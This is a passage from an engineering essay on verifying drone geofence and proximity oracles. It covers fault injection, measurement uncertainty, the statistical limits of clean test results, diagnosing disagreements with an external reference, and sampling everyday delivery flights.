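|---|---|---|---|
| Position estimate offset by 30 m | Flies 22 m outside the fence | 8 m inside: pass | 22 m outside: fail |
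| Mannequin deleted from the detections | Passes it at 4 m | Nobody nearby: pass | 4 m away: fail |
| Frame rotated by 7 degrees, 100 m from the centre | Flies 4 m outside the true fence | 8 m inside: pass | 4 m outside: fail |

Where developers inject a fault determines what they test. If they add 30 metres to the drone's position estimate after its filter, the scoring unit's own receiver reveals the error and the oracle looks independent. But a false satellite signal would still mislead both receivers, and developers have to shift the simulated signals themselves to test for that. Similarly, if they delete the mannequin from the list of detections after the oracle has read it, the oracle still has the detection. Developers should therefore inject each fault before the drone's and the oracle's data paths separate.

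Developers should compare the oracle's distances, as well as its verdicts, with the external reference. If the 30-metre offset points the other way, the drone flies 38 metres inside the fence. An oracle with the same offset reports 8 metres and correctly passes the flight. The 30-metre difference from the external reference still reveals the shared input. The tests also need fault-free flights, because an oracle that fails every flight would catch every breach.

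An easier test uses recorded flights. Developers shift every position in the drone's log by 30 metres and run the oracle again. If any of its results change, that proves the oracle depends on the log, but even if none do, the oracle and the log may still rely on the same satellite signals.

Position faults should include slow drifts as well as jumps. Residual checks are slow to catch drifts, as GPS World notes, so a test that uses only jumps would make an oracle look better than it is.

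An ordinary geofence test does not reveal whether an oracle shares the drone's inputs. *Simulator Failure Injection*, an engineering note from the delivery company DroneUp, describes a fence violation as easy to provoke by sending the simulated aircraft outside its fence. This confirms that the software applies the rule when the position is correct, so an oracle that shares all its inputs with the drone would pass.

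### Published fault-injection studies

Researchers have mostly injected faults to test whether the drone copes with them, not whether an oracle detects the result. In *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, Khan, Ivaki and Madeira (2024) simulated ten PX4 missions over Valencia. They corrupted the accelerometers, gyroscopes or both in seven ways, for 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds, which made 840 faulty flights. They assumed that each fault affected all redundant sensors at once. Even 2-second faults made 80% of missions fail.

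Most of those failures would be a poor test of an oracle because the drone crashed or entered an emergency mode, which is easy to detect. Flights that went wrong less visibly are a better test. When the accelerometers read zero, drones completed 67.5% of missions, mostly after leaving their planned path and recovering. However, Khan and colleagues used PX4's own position estimate to measure the distance flown, and the injected faults could distort that estimate.

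The same three researchers injected GPS faults in *Are UAVs' Flight Controller Software Reliable?* (2022). PX4's filter compensated for small faults, but faults lasting 30 seconds or more had a noticeable effect. The timing of a fault also matters. *Avis* (2021) presents a tool that chooses when to make sensors fail based on the drone's flight modes. It found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as a rival tool and exposed ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. For a delivery drone, developers could time faults for the start of the descent, the release of the parcel and the climb away.

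The best numbers on deleted detections come from simulated cars. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, and in about half of them they altered the information passed from the car's perception to its controls. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. Across all six types of error, the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. One type, a linear drift in perceived positions, reduced this distance without a statistically clear rise in collisions, so an oracle that counted only collisions could have missed its effect. Drones can be tested by injecting errors in the same way, though the odds measured for cars don't apply to them.

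Test software can also be wrong. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports 11,160 simulated tests of a search-and-rescue drone system, some with geofence breaches or GPS noise. The tests revealed 11 kinds of failure, but three were mistakes in the test's own pass-or-fail logic, which didn't account for PX4 reporting one flight mode under another's name. The system's developers had found only one of the eight real faults in 18 months of normal work. The researchers also tested six of the faults in real flights, but not the one caused by GPS noise, because they couldn't control satellite conditions outdoors.

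Mandrioli, Carlsson and Maggio (2025), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put ten faults into the software of a small drone. They ran it on an emulated processor, on the real processor with simulated physics, and in real flight. The test setups sometimes hid a fault or produced a false one. Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making the setups as different from each other as possible, rather than as detailed as possible. This is a good reason to test an oracle both in a simulator and on a range.

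Developers also need a fair way to choose faults. Canedo points out that a fault picked by the oracle's author reflects the same blind spots as the oracle. Software can instead randomize each fault's size, direction, duration and timing.

### Pass, fail and undecided

Even with an external reference, a measured distance has some error. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a palm-sized drone that had to stay 200 millimetres from walls. At one point its software reported 210 millimetres when the true distance was 190, and the drone flew on and hit the wall. An oracle that allowed for a 20-millimetre error would have marked the 210-millimetre reading as undecided.

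Such errors matter more the closer a drone is allowed to fly to something. According to *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025), crewed aircraft keep about 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart, while drones typically need 50 to 200 metres. A 1-metre error is about 0.01% of the distance between crewed aircraft, but 10% of a 10-metre minimum distance from people.

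Suppose the reference locates the drone to within 0.3 metres and a person to within 0.5 metres, and the two clocks may differ by 50 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, that timing error is worth 0.75 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined error is

$$u = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.75^2} = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

For a 10-metre rule, the oracle then scores the smallest measured distance as follows:

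- above 10.95 metres, the flight passes
- below 9.05 metres, it fails
- anything in between is undecided

How cautious this is depends on what the three errors mean. If each is a 95% limit on a normally distributed error, a drone that came to exactly 10 metres would be measured above 10.95 metres, and pass, 2.5% of the time. If they are standard deviations, it would pass 16% of the time, and widening the undecided band to 1.56 metres on each side would reduce that to 5%. The errors could add up to 1.55 metres if they all point the same way, but an error that shifts the drone and the person equally cancels out.

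Timing contributes 62% of the squared error in this example, so better clocks would help more than a better tracker. Cutting the clock error to 10 milliseconds reduces the combined error to 0.60 metres, while tracking the drone perfectly reduces it only to 0.90. For a person who stands still at a surveyed spot, the oracle can ignore the timing error, because a constant clock error doesn't change how close the drone's path came to the person. The full 0.75-metre timing error can apply when the other object is a second drone at the same speed, or when software uses a delayed image to place a person on the map.

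A flight should also count as undecided if the reference lost the drone or if it was too dark for the cameras to find people. Developers have to report these flights. If 1,000 flights include 10 failed flights and 30 undecided ones, the violation rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, even if every verdict is correct. If developers left the undecided flights out, a software version could look safer just because it produced more missing data.

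### What a clean result proves

If an oracle misses a fraction $p$ of violations, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. One miss in 300 raises it to 1.6%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, developers need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

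Each trial must contain a real violation, because an oracle can't miss a violation that didn't happen. Three hundred safe flights would measure only false alarms. The trials must also differ from one another. If developers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the result never changes between repeats, they effectively have 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

The limit applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. Three hundred trials in daylight are no evidence of how the oracle performs at dusk, when detectors miss far more people. If developers divide the 300 trials equally among five kinds of fault, the limit for each kind is 4.9%. A change to the drone's software can also invalidate the result, because the new version may fly where the oracle is weaker. Antonante and colleagues object similarly to proving self-driving cars safe by distance driven, because it would take billions of miles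 and have to be repeated after every update.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing the reasons to doubt a safety claim, which they call defeaters, next to the claim. For a claim based on 300 clean trials, these would include the possibility that the reference loaded the drone's own fence file, or that the real world contains faults nobody injected in the trials.

### When the oracle and the reference disagree

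When the oracle and the reference disagree, the error may be in the reference. Its antenna may be displaced, its clock may be slow, or it may have mistaken one marker pattern for another. The way the difference changes during the flight usually suggests the cause.

| Difference between the two positions | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The same size and direction everywhere | Shifted frame | Put the drone on a surveyed mark |
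| Grows with distance from one point | Rotated frame | Use a second mark far from the first |
| Grows with speed and reverses on the way back | Clock error | Fly the same line in both directions |
| Turns with the drone | Prism or antenna away from the drone's centre | Turn the drone on the spot |
| Grows as the flight goes on | Odometry drift | Return to the starting mark |
| Appears suddenly | Lost satellite fix or swapped markers | Compare the raw data with video |
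| None, but the verdicts differ | Different rule, units or fence version | Run both programs on the same positions |

In the timing example, the oracle and the reference differ by 0.75 metres along the path at 15 m/s, and one flight can't show whether the cause is a shifted frame or a clock error. On the return flight, a shifted frame produces the same difference in the same compass direction, while a clock error produces it in the opposite direction. To find out which clock is wrong, the crew needs a third record, such as a video of a lamp that flashes at a known time.

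Developers should decide on these checks before the test flights. Otherwise they may investigate only the results that make their oracle look bad. They also need to check some of the flights on which the oracle and the reference agree, because both may have used the same misplaced fence. Measuring the distance from a mannequin to a mark under the flight path with a tape measure is enough to expose some of these errors.

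### Checking a sample of everyday flights

One objection is that none of this can scale to a company like Amazon, which makes nearly 6,000 flights a day. The oracle that scores most flights will have to rely on cheaper data, including some from the drone.

The company can still measure how often that oracle is wrong by tracking a random sample of flights. Tracking ten flights a day, or one in 600, would give about 300 in a month. Suppose the cheaper oracle marks 1% of all flights as violations, all correctly, and the external reference finds 3 violations (1%) among 300 tracked flights that the oracle passed. The true violation rate is then about 2%, twice what the oracle reports. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.9%. Still, the company has learned that the oracle may be missing about half of the violations, which it could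 not have learned from the logs.

A random sample of flights is likely to miss rare failures. If one flight in 10,000 has a hidden violation, 300 tracked flights have a 3% chance of including one. The company can track more of the flights where it expects trouble, such as those at dusk or between tall buildings, and weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If dusk flights make up 5% of traffic and 10% of the tracked dusk flights have hidden violations, they add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The company can also inject faults on a test range to produce violations that are too rare to wait for.

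The sample also has to represent ordinary flights. Tracking flights only in easily reached places would leave out the narrow streets where satellite reception is worst. Crews shouldn't know in advance which flights the company will track, and developers should keep the tracked results out of the training data. After a major software update, the company needs a new sample.

Sampling answers the objection well when the company wants to compare software versions or estimate its overall safety, but it can't settle what happened on a particular flight that nobody tracked. Suppose a parent reports a drone over the playground and the log shows it 8 metres inside the fence. Investigators can use the sampled miss rate to judge how far to trust logs in general. To find out what happened on that flight, they would need separate evidence from the same day, such as the parent's phone video.
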